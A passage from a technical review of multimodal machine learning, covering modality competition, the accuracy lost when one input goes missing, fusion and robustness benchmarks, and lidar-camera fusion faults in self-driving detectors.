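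Their explanation starts from the error signal that the encoders share. Suppose that a model chooses between two classes by adding up a score from each input, and let $m$ be the total lead of the correct class. For each training example, the update to every encoder is proportional to

$$1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

which is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong class. If the sound is uninformative so far and has to work alone, $m = 0$ and this factor is 0.5. If the video already provides a lead of 4, the factor is 0.018. The sound encoder then learns about 28 times less from this example than it would have learned alone, because the video has already removed most of the error. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) describes the same tendency as greedy, and measures how fast a network comes to rely on each input.

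The term "modality competition" comes from Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, who proved that this can happen in a simplified late-fusion network. The network has a one-layer encoder for each of two inputs and adds up their outputs. Its weights start at random, so for each class one encoder happens to start slightly closer to a useful feature. If $\Gamma$ is an encoder's overlap with that feature, each training step changes it by roughly

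$$\Gamma \rightarrow \Gamma + \eta A\,\Gamma^{\,q-1}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $A$ is roughly constant and $q$ is at least 3. The larger the overlap, the faster it grows. With $q = 4$, very small steps and starting overlaps of 0.12 and 0.10, the second encoder has only reached 0.18 when the first reaches 1. By then the first encoder is getting the training examples right, the shared error is shrinking, and the second encoder has little left to learn from.

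The more informative input usually wins, but by the theorem, even a much weaker one has some chance of winning. The joint network's error on new cases is therefore roughly an average of the two single-input networks' errors, weighted by how often each input wins. If those errors are 10% and 20%, and the better input wins for 70% of classes, the joint error is about 13%, so using the better input alone would be more accurate.

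This is consistent with the 2021 proof that more modalities help, which assumed a large sample and a model that fits the data as well as possible. The network in the 2022 theorem also fits its training data perfectly, but many settings of the weights do that, and ordinary training leads to one that ignores part of the input. The theorem covers only very simple encoders, but an experiment with product images and text showed the same pattern. The image encoder from the joint model had zero accuracy on some classes, such as "fabric", that an image-only model could recognise.

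### Damage in the encoders and in the layers after them

When an input fails, a weak encoder can cause errors, and so can the later layers, because they have learned to work with features from both inputs and one set is now missing or unusual.

*Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (August 2026) studied cross-attention, a mechanism that lets features from each input adjust those from the other. It tested the dominant input's pathway by itself in seven configurations and found it on average 11.6 points less accurate than a model trained on that input alone. In one case, accuracy on text was 40.3% instead of 76.7%. But the shared classifier had never learned to work from one pathway, so these figures do not show how much of the drop came from the encoder itself deteriorating.

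Yarici and AlRegib (2026), in *MER-DG*, report results that distinguish the two kinds of damage. They trained models to recognise eight cooking actions from video and sound in two kitchens, then tested them in a third. With both inputs, the joint model was right 59.09% of the time, slightly less often than a model trained on video alone. The table shows percentage accuracy in the third kitchen when only one input is available.

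| | Video only | Sound only |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on that input alone | 59.46 | 44.17 |
| Encoder from the joint model, tested alone | 56.53 | 42.32 |
| Whole joint model, other input set to zero | 48.15 | 38.47 |

Without sound, the joint model is 11.3 points worse than the video-only model. The weaker video encoder accounts for 2.9 of these points. The other 8.4 are lost after the encoder, where the fusion layers receive zeros in place of sound features. Without video, the shortfall is 5.7 points, and the sound encoder accounts for 1.9 of them.

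Yarici and AlRegib attribute the weaker encoders to "fusion overfitting". In a quiet kitchen, for example, the sound of chopping always coincides with the movement of the knife, and a model may learn to depend on this match instead of recognising the sound and the movement separately. Background noise in another kitchen then breaks the match. In line with this explanation, the joint model's encoders represented the same action less consistently across kitchens than encoders trained alone, and a classifier could identify the kitchen slightly more often from the joint model's features.

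The accuracy figures less clearly support the idea that the main problem is dependence on the training kitchens. In those kitchens, the joint model's video encoder was 3.2 points worse than one trained alone, compared with 2.9 points worse in the new kitchen. Dependence on the training kitchens should make the loss larger in the new one, while ordinary competition between the inputs would explain a similar loss in both.

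Their remedy adds a penalty in training if an encoder's features stop varying or duplicate one another. This raised the joint model's accuracy in the new kitchen to 62.82%, while its accuracy in the training kitchens hardly changed. It also made the model more robust when they corrupted one input during testing:

| Condition | Ordinary joint model (%) | With the penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs clean | 59.09 | 62.82 |
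| Strong noise on video | 51.14 | 56.27 |
| Strong noise on sound | 54.73 | 59.86 |
| Video set to zero | 38.47 | 43.18 |
| Sound set to zero | 48.15 | 54.27 |

With noisy sound, the ordinary joint model does worse than the video-only model's 59.46%, so adding sound hurts in this case. With noisy video, the joint model still beats the sound-only model's 44.17% by seven points. Much of the penalty's advantage comes from a higher starting score. Beyond that, the penalty reduces the drop by 2.4 points when sound is missing and by 1.0 when video is missing. The researchers added the noise to the encoders' output rather than to the recordings, so these results do not show what a bad microphone or a dirty lens would do.

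Features can also interfere with each other inside the fusion layers. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) describes neurons that combine useful features from one input with noise from another. The noise stops the second input's useful features from improving the prediction, so the network learns to predict without them. This becomes more likely as the number of modalities grows.

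### Removing the image from 27 models

Sui and colleagues ran the broadest test of what happens when one input is removed. They scored each multimodal model with and without its images and compared it with a text-only model of the same architecture, which received a blank in place of the image in both training and testing.

There are nine models:

- three fusion models built from an older language encoder and image encoder, which combine features by concatenation, gating or cross-attention;
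- the same three designs with stronger encoders;
- two "two-tower" models, which encode text and image separately and combine them at the end;
- BLIP-2, a vision-language model, with a classifier added.

Each model decided whether a meme was hateful (Hateful Memes), classified chest X-rays together with their written reports (IU-XRay), and judged whether a sentence was true of a picture (SNLI-VE). The scores are F1, from 0 to 100, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

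The text-only model beat the multimodal model in all 27 settings when the image was missing. With both inputs, the multimodal model beat the text-only model in every setting but one, where they tied. The missing-modality gap averaged 4.74 points and ranged from 0.08 to 20.29. Splitting it as before, using the published scores, gives an average predictive gain of 1.43 points and an average shortfall against the text-only model of 3.31. About 70% of the average gap is therefore a loss compared with never having used images.

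Cross-attention on Hateful Memes is an extreme case. Images raised the score from 68.41 to 68.82, but without them the same model scored 57.63, nearly 11 points below the text-only model. Most shortfalls were much smaller. In 11 of the 27 settings the shortfall was under one point, and scores without images had standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.88 between runs. The average shortfall was 6.9 points on SNLI-VE and about 1.5 on each of the other datasets.

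Part of this may come from the SNLI-VE dataset, where the wording of the sentences gives away many of the answers. Text-only models scored up to 82 on it, even though in principle nobody can judge whether a sentence is true of a picture without seeing the picture. A model that has learned to compare the sentence with the picture has less reason to learn the clues in the wording, so it has less to fall back on. Sui and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the dataset and report that the pattern also appears in datasets without it.

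Removing the text instead produced the same ordering in tests of one cross-attention model on all three datasets. The ordering also appeared on a multiple-choice test about pictures, where a model with both inputs was right 50.79% of the time, a text-only model 47.17%, and the first model without the image 38.94%. Giving the first model the wrong images reduced its accuracy to 39.85%, about as low as with no image.

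### The angle between two layers

Sui and colleagues compared layers of each multimodal model with the same layers of its text-only counterpart to see what had changed. A layer multiplies its list of input features by a table of weights, which amplifies some patterns in the features much more than others. The few patterns it amplifies most span its principal subspace, roughly the part of the signal the layer responds to.

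If each layer had only one such pattern, its subspace would be a line, and the difference between two layers would be the angle between their lines. At 0 degrees the layers would respond to the same pattern, and at 90 degrees to unrelated ones. With several patterns, the method pairs the closest directions in the two subspaces and averages the angles between them. In the cross-attention model with the 20.29-point gap, the average angle was 16 degrees in one of the layers that relate the image to the text and 2 degrees in the final classifier.

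Across all 27 settings, the angle in these interaction layers correlated at 0.91 with the missing-modality gap, after rescaling to make the model families comparable. Within the three families with enough data, the correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.93.

The correlation doesn't show that the rotation causes the failure. A dataset in which images matter more should change a model's weights more, and losing the images should also reduce its performance more. SNLI-VE had the largest gap for eight of the nine models, so differences between datasets could produce much of the correlation. The gap also includes the legitimate gain from images, which no repair could preserve once the image is gone. Some rotation in the layers that handle images is also expected, because the text-only model never saw a real image.

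### Turning one layer back

Changing the angle and measuring the result is a better test of cause. The method that Sui and colleagues propose, Geodesic Unlearning, does this to one layer after training:

1. Train a text-only model with the same architecture.
2. Choose a layer with a large angle in which the representations of wrongly classified cases also lie further towards the wrong class than those of correctly classified ones.
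3. Separate the layer's eight strongest patterns from the rest of its weights.
4. Rotate these patterns three quarters of the way towards those of the text-only model, along the shortest path, and put the layer back together.

The new weights are $W' = R + U\Sigma V(\eta)^\top$, where $V(\eta)$ holds the rotated input patterns and $\eta = 0.75$. The strengths $\Sigma$, the output directions $U$ and the remaining weights $R$ stay the same.

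The researchers also tried retraining models from scratch on examples with and without images, an approach closely related to modality dropout. These are the F1 scores on SNLI-VE for the three models that received both treatments:

| | Cross-attention fusion | Two-tower, averaged | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs, original model | 86.64 | 76.62 | 81.72 |
| Text-only model | 81.85 | 76.52 | 77.51 |
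| Image removed, original model | 66.35 | 74.15 | 70.64 |
| Image removed, one layer edited | 74.41 | 75.58 | 70.65 |
| Image removed, retrained | 79.92 | 76.31 | 75.05 |

In the cross-attention model, the edit closed about half of the gap with the text-only model and lowered the score with both inputs by only 0.11 points. This is good evidence that the layer's orientation contributes to the failure. In BLIP-2, the edit closed almost none of the gap, so the cause there must lie elsewhere or be spread over many layers. The angle alone is a poor guide to which layer to edit. On IU-XRay, editing the layer with the largest angle gained 0.34 points, while editing the layer chosen by both criteria gained 1.41.

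Retraining recovered more than the edit in all three models, but lowered their scores with both inputs by 0.5 to 1.4 points. The edit does not always do less harm. On the multiple-choice test, it raised the score without images by 2.1 points but lowered the score with images by 3.4.

An engineer who can detect when an image is missing has a simpler option, which is to keep the text-only model that the edit requires and switch to it whenever no image arrives. That model beats the edited one in all three columns of the table. The edit mainly avoids the need to store and maintain a second model.

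Sui and colleagues tried to balance the inputs during training with Peng and colleagues' method, which slows the learning of whichever input is ahead. Scores fell in all nine settings they tested, both with and without images. The drop may be partly due to the difficulty of adapting the method to other architectures, but the results give no reason to expect that balanced training also prepares a model for a missing input.

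### Small changes chosen to do the most harm

A model's dependence on one input matters most when the disturbance is chosen to cause errors. Li, Qu and colleagues (2022) tested models on clips with small changes of this kind in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning*. On Kinetics-Sounds, where video dominates, altering only the video cut one model's accuracy from 86.5% to 6.6%, while altering only the sound cut it to 85.6%. The model had hardly learned to use sound, so the unaltered sound could not make up for the altered video.

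The second input did protect the model on AudioSet, a collection of sound events in which neither input dominated as strongly. The scores are mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| | Model with sound and video | Sound-only model |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 0.427 | 0.383 |
| Sound altered | 0.310 | 0.183 |
| Video altered | 0.339 | 0.383 (no video input) |
| Both altered | 0.182 | – |

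Video considerably reduced the harm from altered sound, but it also created a new way to make the model score lower than a simpler one.

Later theoretical work finds the same source of weakness. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (2024) shows that a model can come to rely more on an input because it is informative, even if small changes to that input have large effects, which makes the whole model easy to disturb. For late fusion of two inputs, *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) derives a minimum size for any change that could overturn a correct prediction. This minimum is larger when each input separately favours the correct class by a wide margin. It applies only to predictions that are already correct, so it does not protect against a model that is confidently wrong about a corrupted input.

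## What do general benchmarks show about gains and losses?

Most of the studies so far cover only a few datasets, so they show that an extra input can do harm but not how often it does. Benchmarks address this by running many models on many datasets under the same rules. MultiBench, which Liang and colleagues released in 2021, was the first broad attempt. It has 15 datasets, 10 modalities and 20 prediction tasks in six fields, including healthcare, robotics and finance. The modalities range from film posters to the force sensors on a robot arm. MultiBench also includes code for 20 ways of combining inputs or training models on them, so researchers can try a method from one field on data from another.

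### Gains when every input works

On clean data, the best multimodal method in MultiBench beat the best single modality on 14 of the 15 datasets, but the size of the gain varied widely. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Dataset | Task | Best single modality | Best multimodal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI | Sentiment in video blogs | 74.2 | 83.0 |
| UR-FUNNY | Humour in talks | 58.3 | 66.7 |
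| AV-MNIST | Written and spoken digits | 65.1 | 72.8 |
| MUSTARD | Sarcasm in TV shows | 68.6 | 71.8 |
| MIMIC | Intensive-care records | 76.7 | 78.2 |
| Kinetics-S | Five human actions | 56.5 | 56.1 |

The gain on AV-MNIST is partly artificial. Either the picture or the sound would normally be enough to recognise a digit, so the dataset's designers removed most of the detail from the pictures and added noise to the sound, which forces a model to use both.

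The comparison also overstates how well multimodal models perform, because it uses whichever of several methods scored best on the test. If ten methods are equally good and chance moves each score by about one point, the best of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than it is. The single-modality column also reports the best score, but usually from only two or three inputs. When Liang and colleagues considered only methods that researchers had already proposed for each dataset, the best multimodal method beat the best single modality on eight datasets and did worse on three. On the other four, the table gives the same figure for both, presumably because there was no earlier multimodal method to test.

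In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Rheude and colleagues made a stricter comparison. They ran their 19 re-implemented methods on nine datasets, which have between two and 23 modalities and between 2,199 and 488,131 cases. On each dataset, every method used the same encoders. They split each dataset into five parts, keeping each person's data in one part, and tested on each part in turn.

They also built a deliberately simple fusion model, SimBaMM. It passes each input through its own encoder, converts the results to lists of equal length, and feeds these to a transformer, a standard network that learns which parts of its input to combine. The transformer skips any missing inputs.

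The tuning was careful, but it may have favoured the simple model. The researchers gave that model 500 tuning runs, then started every other method from the resulting settings and gave each one 100 more runs. As a check, they tuned one of the other methods without relying on those settings, and the conclusions stayed the same.

### Complex fusion against simple fusion

Rheude and colleagues treat any difference of less than one percentage point as a practical tie. They use the results from all nine datasets to estimate the probability that a win, a tie or a loss is the most likely result on a new dataset. For Coupled Mamba, the strongest rival to the simple model, these probabilities are 30% for a win, 67% for a tie and 3% for a loss. None of the 15 other methods in the comparison has a higher probability of a win. The comparison leaves out three methods designed for missing data.

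Coupled Mamba's probability of a win rises from 30% to 64% if a gain of half a point is enough to count, and falls to 4% if a win requires two points. So a complex design may well bring a small gain, but a large one is unlikely. On one medical dataset, Coupled Mamba also took 17 times as long to train as the simple model.

Some complex designs fail when there are many modalities. LMF, which multiplies features from all the modalities together, had the highest score of any method on a dataset with two modalities, but it did no better than guessing with 23. MulT needs a separate module for every ordered pair of modalities, or 506 modules for 23 modalities, and it ran out of memory.

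A newer benchmark, *MULTIBENCH++* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reports more success for advanced fusion. It compared six advanced methods with five older ones on 37 datasets, and an advanced method scored best on 27 of them. If all eleven methods were equally good, an advanced method would still score best on about 20 datasets by chance, so the advantage is smaller than the count of 27 suggests.

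The result tables in *MULTIBENCH++* also contain no single-modality baseline, so readers cannot tell from them whether the extra inputs helped. On one hospital dataset, eICU, eight of the eleven methods scored exactly 90.05% at predicting whether patients would die. Methods would get identical scores if they predicted survival for every patient, and the choice of inputs would then make no difference.

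### Multimodal models against one good input

Rheude and colleagues have weaker evidence for their other main claim, that multimodal methods do not reliably beat the best single modality. The estimated average gain over the best single input is 0.2 points for the simple fusion model (95% interval −3.1 to 3.1) and 1.0 point for Coupled Mamba (−2.4 to 3.8). Of the 18 fusion models in this comparison, only DGL has an interval that excludes zero, and it is an estimated 8.3 points worse than the best single input.

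These intervals include both a useful gain and a real loss, so they don't show that extra inputs make no difference. They are wide largely because the effect differs so much between datasets. The table compares the best single input with the simple fusion model. The first four rows give AUROC, the percentage chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing would score 50. The other rows give accuracy in per cent.

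| Dataset | Inputs | Best single input | Simple fusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC HAIM | Laboratory values, X-ray | 70.42 | 69.85 | −0.57 |
| MIMIC Symile | Laboratory values, X-ray, ECG | 64.53 | 63.18 | −1.35 |
| INSPECT | CT scan, health records | 65.68 | 65.56 | −0.12 |
| UK Biobank | 23 kinds of health data | 75.60 | 79.57 | +3.97 |
| CMU-MOSI | Video, sound, text | 40.84 | 32.29 | −8.55 |
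| CMU-MOSEI | Video, sound, text | 51.44 | 49.36 | −2.08 |
| CH-SIMS | Video, sound, text | 54.58 | 50.86 | −3.72 |
| CH-SIMS 2 | Video, sound, text | 42.80 | 43.51 | +0.71 |
| Crema-D | Video, sound | 60.81 | 67.23 | +6.42 |

The largest loss is on CMU-MOSI, where none of the 19 methods matched text alone. Yet in MultiBench, the same dataset showed one of the largest gains. One likely reason is that the studies used different text encoders. Liang and colleagues represented each word by a fixed list of numbers, while Rheude and colleagues used BERT, a language model that takes the surrounding words into account. If BERT extracts more of the sentiment from the words, the face and voice have less to add. The studies also split the data differently and apparently used different numbers of sentiment categories, which may explain part of the discrepancy. In any case, a gain over a weak single-modality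 baseline may disappear when someone improves the baseline.

In UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million people, the task is to predict who will die within ten years. Blood protein measurements alone score 75.9 among the people who have them, but only 54.3 across everyone, with zeros in place of the missing measurements. Health records score 77.3 among people who have them and 75.6 across everyone. Thirteen of the 19 fusion methods beat the best single input, five did worse, and MulT ran out of memory. Redundancy probably explains part of fusion's advantage, because a fusion model can use whatever data each person has.

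The gain on Crema-D, a set of clips of actors expressing emotions, remains after a correction that removed much of the apparent progress of other methods. Rheude and colleagues found that the original tests of DGL and another method, ARL, had clips of the same speakers in both the training and test data, and used the test data to choose which version of each model to keep. When they corrected both faults in the official code, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 67.3% for DGL and from 76.6% to 65.9% for ARL. Both drops are larger than any difference in the table above.

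### How small a difference can a test detect?

The 885 truck-engine cases from Zafar and colleagues allow a closer check of whether a reported gain or loss is more than chance. The task is to identify which of five engine components is at fault. In the table, "codes" means the trouble codes from the trucks' computers.

| Inputs | Accuracy (%) | Difference from text alone | Difference in cases |
|---|---|---|---|
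| Text | 65.3 | – | – |
| Text and sensors | 64.4 | −0.9 | −8 |
| Text and codes | 67.9 | +2.6 | +23 |
| All three | 67.2 | +1.9 | +17 |
| Text and codes, with modality dropout | 68.8 | +3.5 | +31 |

The harm from adding sensors to text amounts to eight cases out of 885. When two models face the same $n$ cases, only the cases that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. If these make up a share $q$ of the total, the standard error of the difference is roughly

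$$\sqrt{q/n}$$

The paper doesn't report $q$. If it were 15%, the standard error would be 1.3 points, and two equally good models would often differ by up to 2.6 points. Both the loss of 0.9 points from adding sensors and the gain of 1.9 points from adding both inputs would fall within that range. A difference of 0.9 points would need about 7,000 cases to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance.

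This calculation leaves out another source of chance, which is that training on different cases would produce a different model. Zafar and colleagues tested their largest gain, 3.5 points, by comparing the two models across the five parts of the data. The result was $p = 0.21$, so two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in five. With that much variation between parts, the gain would have needed to be about 6.5 points to reach significance.

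Zafar and colleagues point out that the 885 cases are all they could match across the manufacturer's databases, so they could not enlarge the set. But a workshop would use the model on future faults, so the uncertainty still matters.

Adding sensors slightly lowered accuracy in all four comparisons that the paper's results allow, where sensors were added to text, to codes, to both, and to both with modality dropout. The comparisons use the same trucks and readings, so they are much weaker evidence than four separate studies, but they suggest that these sensor readings, as the model summarises them, add little to overall accuracy. The accuracy of a different kind of model, based on decision trees, rose from 61.9% with text to 65.5% with all three inputs, which makes it more likely that the codes carry useful information.

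An average can also hide a larger change in a rare fault. On fuel-system faults, accuracy rose from 15% with text alone to 38% with codes and modality dropout, or about 14 more correct cases out of 60. On electronic faults, it fell by 6 percentage points, or about eight cases out of 130. A manufacturer might accept this trade-off if fuel faults are more expensive to miss than electronic ones.

Small test sets cause the same problem in MultiBench. The sarcasm dataset has 138 test clips, so the multimodal gain of 3.2 points comes from about four clips. The table gives the multimodal score as 71.8 ± 0.3, but that margin seems to reflect only repeated runs on the same clips. With a different set of 138 clips, the multimodal or the unimodal score could easily move by four points.

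### Losses when inputs are bad

The single-modality faults in MultiBench imitate the usual problems of each input, such as cropped or flipped images, misspelled text and abbreviations in speech. The shared faults include a stretch of time missing from several modalities at once. Liang and colleagues plot each model's score against the severity of the fault and summarise the curve with two measures:

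- **Relative robustness** is accuracy under imperfect inputs.
- **Effective robustness** is how fast accuracy falls as the inputs get worse, after equalising for accuracy on clean data.

Two invented models show how these can disagree.

| | Clean inputs | Moderate faults | Severe faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| Model B | 70% | 64% | 54% |

Model A has better relative robustness because it is more accurate at every level. But A falls 25 points from its starting accuracy and B falls only 16, so B has better effective robustness. A is still the better choice for any mixture of these conditions.

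Liang and colleagues found that more accurate methods tended to have better relative robustness and worse effective robustness, and very few did well on both. MulT and CCA were among the accurate methods whose performance fell fastest. CCA trains the predictions from different inputs to agree. Both methods tie the inputs closely together, which may be part of the reason.

Some of this pattern is arithmetic, though. If the inputs get so bad that every model is guessing, the model that was most accurate to begin with loses the most accuracy. A model that benefits more from an input can also lose more when that input fails, as with the missing-modality gap. The trend therefore does not prove that making a model more accurate makes it more fragile. It also compares fusion methods with each other, so it does not show whether they fall below a single-modality baseline.

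Rheude and colleagues tested missing inputs on one dataset, MIMIC Symile. Their simple model and three methods designed for missing data all performed similarly as more inputs went missing. The dataset is a weak test of this, because most of the predictive information comes from the X-rays. X-rays alone score 64.5, laboratory values 56.0, and ECGs 49.6, which is no better than guessing. Losing the ECG should therefore barely reduce performance, and if the X-ray is missing, no method can recover much from the other two inputs.

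### Whole inputs missing, or gaps within them

Zheng, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these tests of missing data in *MuteBench*. They tested six fusion models on nine datasets of medical and wearable-sensor signals, with more than 390,000 samples in total. In one condition, they removed 20% or 50% of the input channels. In the other, they kept every channel but cut out blocks of time adding up to 20% or 50% of each signal. They ran each model three times in each condition.

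Removing whole channels did more harm than leaving gaps in every signal on seven of the nine datasets. On Sleep-EDF, which uses brain waves and other body signals to identify stages of sleep, a model called CLIMB had an AUROC of 98.0 with complete data, 97.3 with half of every signal missing, and 94.7 with half of the channels missing. Both changes remove about half of the data, but gaps still leave the model part of every kind of signal.

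Losing a channel matters less when other channels carry the same information. The Chapman dataset contains 12-lead ECGs, in which all the leads record the same heart from different angles. With half of the leads missing, the AUROC of a model called ShaSpec fell only from 85.0 to 84.4. *MuteBench* counts each lead as a channel, so this result is better evidence about redundancy within one kind of signal than about losing a whole kind of signal.

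Filling in missing ECG data helped only when part of the lead remained. On PTB-XL, another ECG dataset, Zheng and colleagues trained a generative model to reconstruct missing stretches from the rest of the same lead. This raised average AUROC for all three classifiers they tested, by up to 3.8 points. When a whole lead was missing, the reconstruction lowered AUROC by 0.6 to 2.8 points compared with filling in zeros. The generative model worked on each lead separately, so it had no data from which to reconstruct a missing lead, and the classifier received an invented signal.

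Zheng and colleagues also compare three families of models. Channel-independent models process each channel separately. Shared-specific models separate the information the inputs share from the information that only one of them carries. Mixture-of-experts models contain several specialised sub-networks and a router that selects which to use for each case. Missing channels reduced AUROC most in the mixture-of-experts family in 16 of 18 combinations of dataset and missing rate. Both exceptions were on WESAD, a stress dataset with only two channels.

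This count depends on how the models are grouped. The paper describes MIRA as a mixture of experts but places it in the channel-independent family for the comparison. If MIRA is moved to the mixture-of-experts family, the count from the published scores falls from 16 of 18 to 13. The pattern remains but is weaker, and it is based on three or four models.

A model can also have the largest drop without having the lowest score. The table shows each model's AUROC, averaged over the datasets and all four missing-data conditions, with drops calculated before rounding.

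| Model | Family in *MuteBench* | Complete data | Missing data | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShaSpec | Shared-specific | 79.9 | 78.7 | 1.2 |
| MIRA | Channel-independent | 79.8 | 77.6 | 2.2 |
| CLIMB | Channel-independent | 81.8 | 79.6 | 2.2 |
| Flex-MoE | Mixture of experts | 78.2 | 75.3 | 2.8 |
| Maestro | Mixture of experts | 85.6 | 82.5 | 3.1 |
| FuseMoE | Mixture of experts | 77.7 | 72.9 | 4.9 |

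Maestro has the second-largest drop but the highest average score with missing data. With half the channels missing, a mixture-of-experts model still had the highest AUROC on five of nine datasets. MultiBench found the same mismatch between relative and effective robustness. An engineer who chose a model by its drop alone would pick ShaSpec, even where Maestro would make fewer mistakes.

The differences between families could also come from size, since the models range from 1 million to more than 800 million parameters. Zheng and colleagues therefore retrained one model from each family at a similar size on two datasets. ShaSpec had the highest scores with missing data on both. On WESAD, its advantage came from a higher starting score. It fell from 78.3 to 71.6 when half of the channels were missing, while Flex-MoE stayed at about 68.

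All of these models were trained on data with the same kind and amount of missing input as the test data, so the main results measure how well a model handles gaps it was trained for. A model trained on complete data could do much worse after losing a sensor. *MuteBench* also has no single-modality baselines, so readers can't tell whether a model with missing input has only lost the gain from its extra modalities or has become worse than a single-modality model.

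### How often real inputs fail, and whether they fail together

Zheng and colleagues chose the missing rates in *MuteBench* as stress levels and state that they are not estimates of how often data go missing in clinics. The rates are high for many uses. If each lead of a 12-lead ECG independently has a 20% chance of being missing, 93% of recordings lack at least one lead. A hospital where one recording in a hundred has a loose lead would have a much smaller average loss, and the ranking of the models could change because accuracy on complete data would matter far more.

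Real faults can also share a cause, as when fog blinds both a camera and a lidar. A transmission error may interrupt every signal from a patient's monitor, and a patient who is too ill to move may miss several tests at once. *MuteBench* leaves such linked failures to future work and always keeps at least one input. It therefore excludes some cases that even independent faults would produce. With two channels and a 50% missing rate, both would be missing a quarter of the time. MultiBench does test faults that affect several modalities together, but it applies them deliberately, so its results cannot show how common they are.

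The imperfections in both benchmarks also leave out inputs that are clean but wrong, such as another patient's laboratory results. An operator needs data from the place where the model will run to count how often each input is missing, noisy or wrong, and how often two inputs fail in the same case.

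## What happens when cameras, lidar and radar are combined in driving?

The cameras, lidar and radar on a self-driving car fail in different ways. A camera records colour and texture, so it can show a brake light or a lane marking, but software has to infer distances from the flat image. Darkness, glare, fog and dirt on the lens degrade that image. Lidar measures distances precisely by timing the return of laser pulses, and produces a cloud of points. The points are sparse far away, fog and snow scatter the pulses, and dark or wet surfaces may return hardly any. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed directly. It works well in fog and darkness, but its picture is coarse and includes stray reflections.

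A detector is a program that draws 3D boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and other objects. Many current detectors merge their sensors in a bird's-eye-view map, which is a form of intermediate fusion:

1. A separate encoder turns each sensor's data into features.
2. The detector places the features on a grid of the ground seen from above. Lidar points already have positions, but for the cameras the detector has to work out how far away each part of the picture is.
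3. It joins the two grids, in the simplest designs by stacking them, and a shared network finds the objects.

The second step requires knowing exactly where each camera points. If a camera has turned by one degree, an object 50 metres away is placed almost 0.9 metres to the side of its true position, nearly two cells on a grid with half-metre cells.

Most of the tests use nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Its cars had six cameras, one lidar and five radars. The benchmarks here leave out the radar, so they give no direct evidence about it.

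They report two scores, both given here on a scale from 0 to 100. Mean average precision, or mAP, rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it raises more false alarms. Half of the nuScenes detection score comes from mAP, and the other half from how accurately the detector describes the objects it finds, including their position, size and speed. A detector that misses almost every object can therefore still get a moderate detection score.

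### Losing the lidar and losing the cameras, 2022 to 2024

The early benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest, because newer detectors do much better. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, simulated seven kinds of fault in three fusion models and two single-sensor models. To imitate a dirty lens, they sprayed mud on transparent film, photographed it and pasted the spots onto the images. These are some of the detection scores on nuScenes:

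| Detector | Clean | Dirty lenses | Only front camera left | Lidar sees front 120° only | No lidar points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointAugmenting (both sensors) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 46.5 | 37.7 | 0 |
| MVX-Net (both sensors) | 66.1 | 57.6 | 41.7 | 43.1 | 0 |
| TransFusion (both sensors) | 70.9 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 45.8 | 0 |
| CenterPoint (lidar only) | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 43.0 | 0 |
| DETR3D (cameras only) | 43.4 | 29.0 | 20.5 | 43.4 | 43.4 |

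Without lidar points, none of the three fusion models found any objects, even though their cameras were working, because each model needs lidar before it can use the images. PointAugmenting and MVX-Net attach image features to lidar points, and TransFusion uses lidar to propose where objects might be before it uses the images.

Camera faults hardly lower TransFusion's score, but Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the cameras add little to it. Adding them improves the score by only 1.5 points. MVX-Net relies more on cameras, and it scores below the lidar-only detector when the lenses are dirty. These detectors differ in more than their sensors, so the comparison is rough.

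Training on simulated faults raised MVX-Net's average score from 56.7 to 59.2 under camera faults, but lowered it from 47.3 to 46.1 under lidar faults and from 66.1 to 65.0 on clean data.

RoboBEV is a fairer test of whether the second sensor was worth having, because it includes single-sensor versions of the same detector, BEVFusion. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) applied eight kinds of camera fault at three severity levels. They left out fog and snow when testing fusion models because both would also affect the lidar.

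BEVFusion scored 71.38 with clean camera and lidar data, and its lidar-only version scored 69.28. With degraded cameras, the fusion model usually stayed ahead of lidar alone, scoring 70.18 with overexposed images, 69.77 with motion blur and 69.63 with several cameras missing. In simulated darkness it scored 67.87, 1.41 points below lidar alone. The paper describes this as a fall from 69.28 to 67.87, but 69.28 is the lidar-only score, and the fusion model fell from 71.38.

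Xie and colleagues also blacked out the cameras completely, and in another test removed all lidar points outside a 90-degree view to the front. They kept the front points because no fusion model worked without any lidar.

| Condition | Detection score, both sensors | Detection score, healthy sensor alone | mAP, both sensors | mAP, healthy sensor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras black | 68.0 | 69.3 (lidar) | 62.5 | 64.7 |
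| Lidar limited to the front | 33.4 | 41.2 (cameras) | 7.9 | 35.6 |

With black camera images, the fusion model scores 3.4 points lower than with clean ones. This erases the roughly 2.1 points that cameras had added and leaves the model about 1.3 points below the lidar-only model. Damage to the lidar is far worse. With lidar for only a quarter of its surroundings and clean camera images of all of them, the fusion model has a detection score about eight points below the camera-only model's. That gap understates the failure, since the fusion model's mAP is less than a quarter of the camera-only model's.

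### Which faults do the most damage?

*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five fusion detectors on ten faults, each at three levels of severity. The table shows how much of their detection score on clean data the detectors kept, averaged over all five.

| Fault | Sensor affected | Share of clean score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer laser beams (16, 8 or 4 instead of 32) | Lidar | 69% |
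| Sensors misaligned in space | Both | 73% |
| Fog | Both | 73% |
| Sensors misaligned in time | Both | 77% |
| Snow | Both | 78% |
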